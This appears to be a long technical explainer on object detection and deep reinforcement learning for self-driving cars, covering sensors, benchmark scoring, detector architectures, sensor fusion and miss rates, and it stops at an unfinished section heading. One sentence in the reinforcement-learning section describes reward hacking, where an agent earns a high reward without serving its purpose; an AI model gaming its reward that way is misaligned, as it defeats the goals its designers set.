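# Object detection and deep reinforcement learning in self-driving cars: uses, failure modes and reliability

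## What a driving car must detect, and where reinforcement learning comes in

Object detection means finding every object of interest in sensor data and giving each one a class, a position and a size. In a self-driving car, the data come from cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The objects are other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic cones, barriers and anything else the car could hit. Self-driving cars mostly detect them with deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. These networks learn to detect objects from examples that people have labelled. Reinforcement learning is another way to train a network, in which the network tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. Researchers have applied it both to detection and to the driving that depends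 on detection.

Most cars with automated functions process data in stages. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists these as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Detection is part of perception, so every later stage works from its output. A detector typically passes on a box and a class label for each object and discards the rest of the scene. Errors also carry over into later stages. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The main alternative is an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Such a model need not produce a list of objects, but it still has to react to them.

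For each object, a detector reports a bounding box, which is a rectangle in a camera image or a cuboid with a heading in three dimensions. Many driving detectors also report a speed. Each box has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) explains that engineers then set a detection threshold, and only boxes that score above it count as detections. The system can fail to report a real object (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a false detection). Raising the threshold produces fewer false detections but more missed ones. A false detection may make the car brake unnecessarily, but a missed one may make it hit a person, so *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats misses as the more serious error for pedestrians, cyclists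 and other vulnerable road users.

The consequences of a missed detection also depend on whether a human is supervising. In driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a human must constantly supervise and catch what the system misses. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation that reflect this difference. Up to level 2, a human drives or supervises. At level 3, the human may stop supervising but must take over on request. At level 4, the system drives and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong, provided the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. A detector that is good enough for driver assistance may therefore be far from good enough for driverless operation. Crash statistics from supervised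 cars also cannot show how safe the system would be alone, because they reflect the combined performance of the system and the driver.

### How benchmarks score a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that human annotators drew, known as the ground truth. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{overlap of the two boxes}}{\text{area or volume that they cover together}}$$

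Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, suppose a car seen from above is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the predicted box has the right size and heading but lies 1 m too far forward. The overlap is 3 m by 2 m, or 6 m². Each box covers 8 m², so together they cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², and the IoU is 6/10 = 0.6. The IoU is also 0.6 when calculated with volumes instead of areas, provided the predicted box has the right height.

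That box fails on KITTI, a driving benchmark from 2012 that researchers still use. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires 70% overlap for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The box counts as a false detection, and the car also counts as missed unless another box matches it.

If a box of length L slides forward by d, its IoU with the original box is (L − d)/(L + d). For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a threshold of 0.7 therefore tolerates an error of about 0.7 m lengthwise or 0.35 m sideways. Distance is hard to judge from a single camera, and *Monocular 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting Trained End-to-End Using Intersection-over-Union Loss* (2019) reports that a depth error of one percent is often enough to miss the threshold even when the rest of the box is perfect. At 70 m, a one percent error is 0.7 m, which is about the full lengthwise tolerance.

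IoU penalises position errors even more heavily for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 m square and the prediction is off by 0.6 m, the two boxes no longer overlap and the IoU is 0. The same error gives the 4 m car an IoU of 3.4/4.6 = 0.74, which still passes. Partly for this reason, *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset and benchmark with recordings from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the centres must be closer than a threshold, which is set in turn to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and that separate measures record errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. The car box that lies 1 m too far forward counts as found at 2 m and 4 m, but it was wrong on KITTI, so scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

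nuScenes also limits the range at which it evaluates each class: 50 m for vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and two-wheelers, 30 m for cones and barriers. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds. Whatever a detector does beyond that distance, where a motorway car needs it, has no effect on the score.

Once there is a rule for matching, two fractions describe a detector at a given confidence threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the standard way to turn these into one number: vary the confidence threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. That area is the average precision (AP) for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. As a sum over thresholds, with P for precision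 and R for recall,

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

In a scene with four cars, a detector reports five boxes. In order of falling confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a false detection, a hit and a false detection. The first two hits each raise recall by 0.25 at a precision of 1. The third hit raises recall by another 0.25, but only three of the four boxes so far are correct, so precision is 0.75. AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 ≈ 0.69. The last false detection does not lower AP because no hit follows it. The fourth car, which no box matches at any threshold, reduces the highest possible AP from 1 to 0.75. KITTI approximates the area by averaging precision at 40 levels of recall; until October 2019 it used 11.

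The top entry on KITTI's list for car detection in camera images has a nearly perfect AP of 98.06% at moderate difficulty. But the moderate level covers only cars that are at least 25 pixels tall, no more than partly hidden, and at most 30% cut off by the edge of the image. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images. And AP gives every object of a class the same weight, whether it is in the self-driving car's path or across the street.

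### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

In supervised learning, every training input comes with its correct answer. For a detector, the input is an image or a lidar scan, and the answer is the set of boxes that annotators drew. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The loss is differentiable, so it has a gradient, which shows how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss.

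Most driving detectors use supervised learning, which requires labelled data. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) note in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* that labelling 3D boxes by hand takes skilled workers and special tools, and that rare but dangerous scenes, such as encounters with emergency vehicles or extreme weather, are hard to record.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with a reward, a number that rates what the network did, instead of the correct answer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents it as a generalisation of supervised learning in which the reward need not be differentiable and the best action need not be known in advance, as long as the reward can be measured afterwards. The training signal is less informative than in supervised learning. A reward of 0.3 does not indicate what would have earned 0.9,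 so the network has to try alternatives, and the reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it.

The formal frame is the Markov decision process. Le, Rathour and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Computer Vision*, define it by five elements:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, \gamma)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the agent (the learner) can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A single camera frame from a moving car does not meet this condition because it does not show how fast things are moving, so designers feed in several frames or give the network a memory.

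A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In deep reinforcement learning it is a network, written

$$\pi(a \mid s)$$

for the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

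With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The agent's behavior then depends on the choice of reward. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the reward's intended purpose is now called reward hacking.

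Two families of methods recur in work on detection and driving. One estimates how good each action is. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in a state and puts out one number $Q(s, a)$ for each available action. That number estimates the return if the agent takes the action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Training moves it toward a target that comes from the Bellman equation:

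$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

Here $\theta^-$ stands for an older copy of the network's weights. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and if the network's current estimate is 2.0, training raises it. This resembles supervised learning with 2.8 as the correct answer, except that the answer depends on the network's own estimate and changes as the network learns. These changes can make training oscillate or diverge, and Jaeger and Geiger explain that updating the older copy only occasionally makes training more stable. Mnih and colleagues also stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently. Their network learned seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, beat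 all earlier methods on six of them and surpassed a human expert on three. DQN suits problems with a small number of possible actions, because it has to compare a value for each.

Policy gradient methods skip the value estimates and adjust the policy directly. In its basic form the rule is

$$\nabla J(\pi) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected return and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the situations and actions that the policy itself produces. In words: sample actions, observe the return, and make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The gradient passes through the policy only, so the reward can come from any program, simulator or human rater. The weakness is noise. Jaeger and Geiger give the case of a chess policy that plays a perfect opening and then blunders: the loss makes all the good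 opening moves less likely as well. Subtracting a baseline, for instance the return that the agent would expect from that state anyway, reduces the noise.

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning overlap. Jaeger and Geiger show that if an image classifier gets a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, the policy gradient leads to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss of supervised classification. They also trained an image classifier by Q-learning on a small labelled dataset and got 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% with cross-entropy. So there is little reason to expect much from reinforcement learning when every input has a correct answer and the task requires only one prediction.

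### Several uses under one name

"Object detection with deep reinforcement learning" has several meanings, which differ in what counts as an action and what earns the reward. In *Object Detection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei and Li, 2022), it means an agent that locates an object through a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer work on large models, including vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The reward for these models can be based on how much an output overlaps with the ground truth, which a program can check automatically. In driving, the phrase may also refer to a policy that steers the car and receives detections as input.

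| Use | Action | Typical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and refining a box | Shift or resize the box, or stop | Rise in IoU |
| Fine-tuning a detector | Output a set of boxes | Agreement with the labelled boxes |
| Choosing where to look | Pick a region or a sensor setting | Accuracy, less the cost of looking |
| Driving | Steer, accelerate, brake | Progress, with penalties for collisions |
| Searching for failures | Change the scene or the traffic | An error by the detector or the car |

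There are four main reasons to use reinforcement learning despite the extra difficulty. First, it needs only the value of an evaluation score such as AP, which has no useful gradient. Second, it can search for an object in steps, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, avoids checking every possible location. Third, a system can save limited computing time and sensing by attending only to the parts of a scene that matter. Fourth, a car's actions change what its sensors pick up next, which a fixed set of labelled examples does not capture.

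Jaeger and Geiger illustrate the last of these with a network that learns to steer by copying expert drivers. The experts stay near the centre of the lane, so the data contain no examples of recovery from a drift. When the network makes a small error, it receives inputs unlike any in its training data (out-of-distribution inputs), steers worse, and drifts further. An agent that gathers its own experience, normally in a simulator, encounters such states during training.

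Jaeger and Geiger name IoU as an objective that supervised learning cannot optimise, yet *Monocular 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting*, the 2019 work on depth errors, used it as a training loss. Both positions make sense because IoU changes smoothly as a box moves, and so provides a gradient, only while the two boxes overlap. Once they separate, it stays at 0. The pass mark is harder to optimise because a car box changes from failure to success at an IoU of 0.7, and small improvements on either side of that threshold don't affect the result. mAP is also difficult because it is calculated over a whole dataset, not for each image. Reinforcement learning cannot use mAP directly either and needs a reward for each image that rises and falls with it. *TARS* (2026) uses such a reward, adding up the IoU of the matched boxes and dividing by the number of predicted or labelled boxes, whichever is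 larger.

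## How networks turn lidar, radar and camera data into objects

A detector computes its output boxes in many steps, and it can lose an object at almost any of them. Lidar, cameras and radar record different physical quantities, so networks process each kind of data differently before combining them.

### What each sensor measures

A lidar sends out laser pulses in known directions and times their reflections to measure the distance to each surface. One sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have a reflectance value (how strongly the surface returned the pulse). *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) reports about 30,000 points per frame for the 32-beam lidar in the nuScenes dataset and about 180,000 for the 64-beam lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset.

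Lidar measures distance accurately, but its points get sparser with range. If neighbouring beams are 1° apart vertically, the gap between them is 0.17 m at 10 m and 0.87 m at 50 m, where at most two beams hit a standing adult. The points also carry no colour. Li, Liu and Shen (2019) note in *Multi-Sensor 3D Object Box Refinement for Autonomous Driving* that rain and car windows disturb the reflections.

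A camera records colour and texture at every pixel, which helps to tell a cyclist from a post. It does not measure distance. A network can estimate distance roughly from an object's height in the image:

$$z \approx f\,\frac{h}{h_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $h$ is the object's real height, $h_{\text{img}}$ its height in pixels and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 34 pixels tall in the image is 50 m away if they are a 1.7 m adult, but only 35 m away if they are a 1.2 m child. Li and colleagues start from this estimate and train a network to predict the correction. Two cameras side by side (stereo) give better depth estimates, but only over a limited range.

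A radar sends out radio waves, which fog and glare affect less than light. Their travel time gives the range. Their change in frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, in a single measurement. But this radial speed covers only motion along the line of sight:

$$v_r = v\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the object's direction of travel and the line of sight. A car that drives straight at the radar at 10 m/s gives a reading of 10 m/s, and a pedestrian who crosses at a right angle gives a reading near zero. Conventional automotive radar also returns few points and, as Dokgoz, Doruk and Ates (2026), in *RLG-TPV*, point out, little information about height.

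### From lidar points to boxes

Many detection networks rely on convolution, which slides small learned filters over a regular grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. A point cloud has no such grid, so *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) creates one by dividing the ground into cells 16 cm square. The points above each cell form a pillar.

The network describes each point with nine numbers: three coordinates, the reflectance, three offsets from the average position of the points in the pillar, and two offsets from the pillar's centre. A small layer turns these into 64 features, and for each feature the network keeps the highest value among the pillar's points. The result is a top-down image with 64 channels instead of three colours. Ordinary 2D convolutions then process this image at three resolutions, so each cell's final features also reflect its surroundings.

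To detect cars in the KITTI dataset, the grid covers 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to each side and has 220,000 cells. Only 6,000 to 9,000 of them contain points. The whole calculation took 16 ms on a desktop computer, but KITTI uses only the part of the point cloud within the front camera's image, roughly 10%. A self-driving car has to process the full point cloud, possibly on slower hardware.

CenterPoint, Yin and colleagues' detector, can start from the same pillars. It then predicts a heatmap for each class, with a value between 0 and 1 in every cell. A cell with a higher value than its eight neighbours marks the centre of an object, and the value is the confidence score. For that cell, other parts of the network predict the centre's position within the cell and the object's height above ground, dimensions, heading and velocity. The velocity estimate needs the previous frame as well as the current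 one.

A lidar often hits only one side of a car, so the features at the car's centre may contain little information. CenterPoint therefore has a second stage that also takes features from the middle of each side of the predicted box and corrects the box and its confidence score. On Waymo data, the second stage raised the benchmark score for pedestrians from 62.7 to 65.3. It did not improve results on nuScenes, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the sparser lidar data.

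If no laser pulse returns from an object, none of these layers can recover it from that scan. The detector also cannot report anything beyond the edge of the grid, which in PointPillars is 48 m ahead for pedestrians and cyclists. Coarse cells reduce accuracy most for small objects. Two pedestrians whose centres fall in neighbouring cells of the heatmap can produce only one peak. When Lang and colleagues enlarged the cells in PointPillars from 16 to 28 cm, it reached 105 frames per second but lost accuracy, mainly on pedestrians and cyclists and hardly at all on cars. PointPillars also missed partly hidden and distant cars, and confused pedestrians with cyclists, poles and tree trunks.

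### Matching predictions to labels, and the loss

Training compares predicted boxes with labelled ones, so it needs a rule for matching them. PointPillars uses anchors, which are template boxes of a typical size, placed at every position in the output grid in two orientations. The car anchor is 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide. An anchor counts as a car if its IoU with a labelled car, seen from above, is over 0.6 or is the highest of any anchor for that car. Of the remaining anchors, those with an IoU below 0.45 count as background, and the loss excludes the rest.

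This grid has about 110,000 car anchors, and a scene may contain ten cars. Almost all anchors are therefore background, and most are easy to classify. Their many small losses could add up to more than the losses from the few difficult cases. The focal loss reduces the weight of easy cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and Lang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\gamma$ to 2. Under plain cross-entropy, $-\log p$, the loss for a hard anchor with $p = 0.1$ is about 22 times the loss for an easy one with $p = 0.9$. The focal loss also multiplies each loss by $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.81 for the hard anchor and 0.01 for the easy one, so the ratio rises to about 1,770.

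Label errors get the same high weight. Lang and colleagues found real objects in KITTI that the annotators had missed. If a network confidently detects such an object during training, the loss penalizes the detection heavily, which pushes its score down.

For anchors that match an object, a second loss measures the error of the box. The network predicts corrections to the anchor, among them

$$\Delta x = \frac{x^{gt}-x^{a}}{d^{a}}, \qquad \Delta w = \log\frac{w^{gt}}{w^{a}}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \sin(\theta^{gt}-\theta^{a})$$

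where $gt$ marks the labelled box, $a$ the anchor, and $d^a$ is the anchor's diagonal on the ground. The car anchor has a diagonal of 4.2 m, so a car 0.42 m further forward than the anchor requires a correction of 0.1. The loss, called smooth L1, grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, which limits the influence of a single bad box. The sine is zero for a box that faces exactly the wrong way, so the network needs a third loss to learn which end of a car is the front.

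Anchors in two orientations fit turned objects poorly. CenterPoint has no anchors. It learns to predict a heatmap with a bell-shaped peak at each labelled centre, and the focal loss measures how far the prediction is from that target. Centres did clearly better than anchors for objects at 30° to 45° to the grid. For pedestrians at these angles in Waymo data, average precision weighted by heading accuracy was 35.7 with centres and 26.5 with anchors. For vehicles, it was 51.6 with centres and 45.4 with anchors. Yin and colleagues say this matters when the car turns left, because the surrounding traffic is then at an angle to it.

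The labels also limit what a detector can learn. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that nuScenes has no labels for road users completely hidden from the car's sensors. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, the benchmark also excludes labelled objects from scoring if they produced no lidar or radar returns. Whether a detector finds a pedestrian visible only to the camera may therefore not affect its score.

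### Getting camera images onto a bird's-eye view

A planner needs positions on the road, but a camera gives positions in an image. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, proposed a way to convert one into the other inside the network. For each location in the image, the network predicts a list of features $\mathbf{c}$ and a probability $\alpha_d$ for each of a set of possible depths, from 4 to 45 m in steps of 1 m. It then places a copy of the features at every depth along the camera ray, scaled by the probability of that depth:

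$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

In the "lift" step, if the network gives 20 m a probability of 0.7 and 21 m a probability of 0.3, the features appear at both distances with those weights. The "splat" step uses the known position and direction of each camera to place all these weighted features on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 0.5 m square, and adds up the features in each cell. The rest of the calculation resembles a lidar detector's. The depth options stop at 45 m, so the features of an object farther away can only end up too close or spread along the camera ray.

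Depth is the weak point of this method even at short range. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *BEVDepth*, replaced the predicted depths in such a detector and measured the effect on nuScenes:

| Depth given to the detector | mAP | Position error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned from the detection loss | 28.2 | 0.77 m |
| Random, spread over several depths | 24.5 | 0.84 m |
| Random, one depth per location | 17.6 | 0.92 m |
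| Correct depth from lidar | 47.0 | 0.39 m |

The learned depths were only slightly better than random ones. Li and colleagues argue that detection can work as long as some of an object's features land in the right place, so the detection loss alone does little to correct the rest. BEVDepth adds a loss that compares the predicted depths with lidar points projected into the image. With this loss, the average depth error on objects fell from 303% of the true distance to 23%. The vehicles that collect the training data need lidar, but a car running the trained network does not.

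BEVFormer (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) works in the opposite direction, starting from the cells of the bird's-eye-view grid. For each cell, it takes four points at different heights, calculates where they would appear in the camera images, and collects image features around those locations. The network learns where to sample and how much weight to give each sample, a mechanism called attention. It does not have to predict depth explicitly, but depth remains ambiguous because all points along one camera ray appear at the same pixel.

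BEVFormer also keeps the grid from the previous moment, shifts it to account for the car's movement, and combines it with the new one. In a comparison on nuScenes, this reduced the average speed error from 0.84 to 0.38 m/s. For objects that were at most 40% visible, recall rose by more than 6 percentage points, since an object that is mostly hidden may have been in plain view a second earlier.

The gap between cameras and lidar depends heavily on how precisely a benchmark requires objects to be located. Li and colleagues compared BEVFormer, which uses cameras, with PointPillars, which uses lidar, on Waymo vehicles. When a detection only had to lie near the object's centre, as in nuScenes, AP was 44.0 for cameras and 83.8 for lidar. Under Waymo's measure, which also accounts for heading, cameras scored 28.0 and lidar 86.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 6.1 and 63.8 respectively at 0.7. Many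 of the vehicles counted as missed by the camera network at the 0.7 threshold had therefore been detected, but placed too inaccurately.

### Radar returns, moving and stationary

Every stationary object straight ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s approaches it at 20 m/s, whether it is a stopped truck, a metal sign above the road or a drain cover. A radar that hardly measures height cannot easily tell them apart. Many driver assistance systems therefore discard or discount returns whose speed matches that of the stationary surroundings, to avoid braking for signs and drain covers. This filter can remove the stopped truck too, unless another sensor confirms that it is there. It can also remove a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, because their radial speed is close to that of the background.

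Newer 4D imaging radar uses more antennas to measure elevation as well as range, horizontal direction and speed, and returns a denser point cloud. With elevation, a detector can distinguish a truck on the road from a sign above it, so there is less need to discard stationary returns. Networks designed for lidar can also process radar point clouds. Lang and colleagues note that PointPillars could do so without hand-tuning.

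Conventional radar produces few points, and the main question is how much they should influence detection. *CenterFusion* (2020) first detects objects in the camera image and then attaches radar returns to them. The radar improves the estimates of these objects' distance and speed, but it cannot add an object that the camera missed.

RLG-TPV, the 2026 network of Dokgoz and colleagues, brings radar in earlier, while it is still deciding where along a camera ray the image features belong. Each sample from the image gets the weight

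$$w = P(d)\,D\,(1 + O_R)$$

where $P(d)$ is the probability of depth $d$ according to the network, $D$ is the number of possible depths, and $O_R$ indicates radar returns at that depth and in that direction. If all depths are equally likely, $P(d)\,D$ equals 1, and a radar return with $O_R = 1$ doubles the weight. Where there is no return, the camera features keep their weight, so a lack of radar evidence does not erase an object. Because the radar hardly measures height, $O_R$ is the same for the whole image column, from the road surface to the sky.

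RLG-TPV also uses Doppler speed to shift features from earlier frames to where a moving object should be now. Dokgoz and colleagues report 30.7% lower speed error and 31.9% lower heading error than CRN, an earlier camera-radar network. The shift applies only where the radar indicates motion above a threshold, so it helps less with objects that move across the line of sight.

### Fusion on a shared grid

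Once lidar and camera features are both on a bird's-eye-view grid, combining them is simple. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) compares this with two older approaches. Projecting lidar points into the camera image distorts the geometry, because neighbouring pixels can belong to surfaces that are far apart. Attaching image features to lidar points discards most of the image, because with a 32-beam lidar only about 5% of the camera features coincide with a point.

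BEVFusion places both sets of features on the grid, joins them cell by cell, and applies further convolutions. A typical frame produces about 2 million camera feature points, and adding them up by cell originally took more than 500 ms, too long for a moving car. Liu and colleagues calculated in advance which cell each point belongs to, which is possible because the cameras are fixed to the car. Together with a faster summation, this reduced the time to 12 ms.

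Depth errors cause problems here too. If the camera branch places a pedestrian 2 m behind the lidar position, the camera and lidar evidence falls into different cells. Liu and colleagues rely on the convolutions after the merge to correct such local shifts. If the shift is large, the evidence may stay split into two weak signals, neither of which reaches the detection threshold.

Fusion can also make a network depend on one sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) removes a sensor's data with a probability of 15% during training, so that the network has to learn to work without it. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps camera, lidar and fused branches that each make their own predictions.

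### Thresholds, duplicate boxes and tracking

The confidence threshold then removes the weak candidates from the many the network has scored. Even a threshold that looks moderate can discard much of what a camera network has found. In the BEVDepth experiments, Li and colleagues measured how many of the heatmap locations that should have indicated an object scored above the threshold. Without depth supervision, 42% did at a threshold of 0.3, 18% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.7. Depth supervision raised these figures to 45%, 22% and 8%. These are shares of grid locations, and several locations can belong to one object, so the share of missed objects may be lower.

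One object often produces several overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest box that remains. PointPillars sets the limit at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. The predicted boxes of two pedestrians can also overlap if they are standing close together. For example, two people stand side by side with their centres 0.6 m apart, and each has a box 0.6 m wide. If each predicted box is shifted 0.2 m towards the other, the boxes' centres are 0.2 m apart and the IoU is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With slightly larger errors, the procedure deletes the box with the lower score, and one person goes undetected.

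BEVFormer and many later detectors skip this step. They have a fixed number of queries, each of which outputs one object or none, and training pairs every labelled object with exactly one query. A second query that outputs the same object counts as wrong, so the network learns to avoid duplicates. The network can't detect more objects than it has queries. MambaFusion has 300, which is enough for most scenes.

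A tracker links detections over time, which gives each object a history and can cover short gaps in detection. CenterPoint's tracker uses the predicted velocity to calculate where each detected object was in the previous frame and matches it to the closest object there. If a tracked object has no match, the tracker moves it along at its last known velocity for up to three frames and then deletes it. Three frames last 1.5 seconds at the two labelled frames per second of nuScenes, but only 0.15 seconds at the lidar's full 20 scans per second. *Tracking Objects as Points* (2020) describes a tracker that feeds earlier positions back into the network, which can use them to detect objects in the new frame.

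Tracking doesn't help with an object the detector has never found, such as a child who has just stepped out from behind a van. Waiting for a second detection to confirm the first would remove some false detections but delay the response. The tracker can also attach a detection to the wrong object, which gives both objects a false history. On the nuScenes test set, Yin and colleagues counted 22,928 missed objects, 18,612 false detections and 760 switched identities for CenterPoint. An older tracker with a Kalman filter, which predicts motion from a fixed physical model, missed 75,730 objects.

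### Scores by sensor set, and what every sensor misses

Two 2026 papers give scores for all the main sensor combinations on the nuScenes validation set. Dokgoz and colleagues tested their own camera-radar network. Cao, Jaber and colleagues reran established detectors under uniform conditions in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, so their scores are not the current records.

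| Sensors | Network | mAP |
|---|---|---:|
| Cameras | StreamPETR | 55.0 |
| Cameras and radar | RLG-TPV | 49.8 |
| Lidar | TransFusion-L | 65.5 |
| Cameras and lidar | BEVFusion | 68.5 |
| Cameras and lidar | GAFusion | 72.1 |

The two networks process images differently, so the lower score for cameras and radar does not mean that radar makes detection worse. Lidar raises the score the most, and adding cameras to lidar raises it by a few more points.

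Many papers also give the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with the benchmark's five error measures:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1, e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The errors $e_i$ cover only boxes that match a real object, so a missed pedestrian lowers mAP but does not count as an error in position or speed. RLG-TPV has an NDS of 59.6, almost ten points above its mAP, because its matched boxes are fairly accurate.

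Neither score shows which objects a detector misses. Cao and colleagues ran StreamPETR on the camera images and TransFusion-L on the lidar data, with a confidence threshold of 0.3, and checked which of the 187,544 labelled objects in the validation set each detector found. Both detectors found 37.8% of them, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%.

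| Objects | Found by neither detector |
|---|---:|
| Cars | 23.0% |
| Pedestrians | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 46.0% |
| Up to 10 m away | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 58.3% |

These figures overstate how many objects a car would fail to notice. Only about 122,000 of the labelled objects are within the range that the benchmark scores. Cao and colleagues also counted an object as detected only if its predicted box had an IoU above 0.3 with the labelled box in bird's-eye view. A pedestrian's box 0.6 m wide fails that test if it is 0.33 m off to one side, so some of the pedestrians in the table were detected but placed slightly wrong. The count also uses single frames, without a tracker to fill in missed detections.

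The camera and lidar detectors tend to miss the same objects. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss 21% of objects (0.536 × 0.398), but they actually missed 31%. Distance is part of the reason, because faraway objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But even among objects 10 to 30 m away, both detectors missed 20%, compared with the 13% expected if misses were independent. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates how often both detectors miss an object.

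The sensors complement each other for some objects. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few laser pulses. Cao and colleagues used such patterns to map how reliable each sensor is at each place around the car, and added the map to four fusion networks. TransFusion, a camera-lidar network, gained 1.3 points of mean average precision (mAP). GAFusion, which already adapts its fusion to the scene, gained 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

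### Marking space as occupied

Boxes describe some obstacles poorly. For example, a box around a mobile crane with its arm extended would include a lot of free space. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is occupied. Many networks also predict a class for each occupied voxel, but a planner can avoid the voxel without knowing its class. This can help with objects for which the detector has no class, provided the training data was varied enough for the network to recognise them as solid.

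Occupancy prediction starts in the same way as detection, with sensor features in a common 3D space or on several planes through it. The last layer then gives a probability for each voxel instead of a list of boxes, so it needs no anchors or non-maximum suppression. The computation required rises quickly with resolution. An area of 100 by 100 m with a height of 8 m contains 640,000 voxels at a size of 0.5 m, and eight times as many at 0.25 m. A thin object such as a pole or cable fills only a small part of a large voxel, and the network may mark that voxel as free.

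Gaps in the labels also limit occupancy prediction. The labels usually come from lidar, which cannot measure what lies behind a surface, so a voxel without a laser return may be free or hidden. Labels can also come from boxes. Philion and Fidler's network predicts where vehicles cover a grid on the ground, but it is trained on the outlines of labelled boxes, so it learns nothing about unlabelled obstacles. Occupancy alone also does not identify which filled voxels belong together or how they move. A planner needs both pieces of information to predict that a cyclist will turn, so occupancy usually supplements detection and tracking rather than replacing them.

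## Agents that find an object by moving a box step by step

The detectors in the previous section score every location and output all their boxes in one pass. An agent can instead search for an object by starting with a box around most of the image, then moving and resizing the box until it fits the object. Researchers first trained such agents on ordinary photographs and later used them to correct the 3D boxes of cars.

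### Eight moves and a trigger

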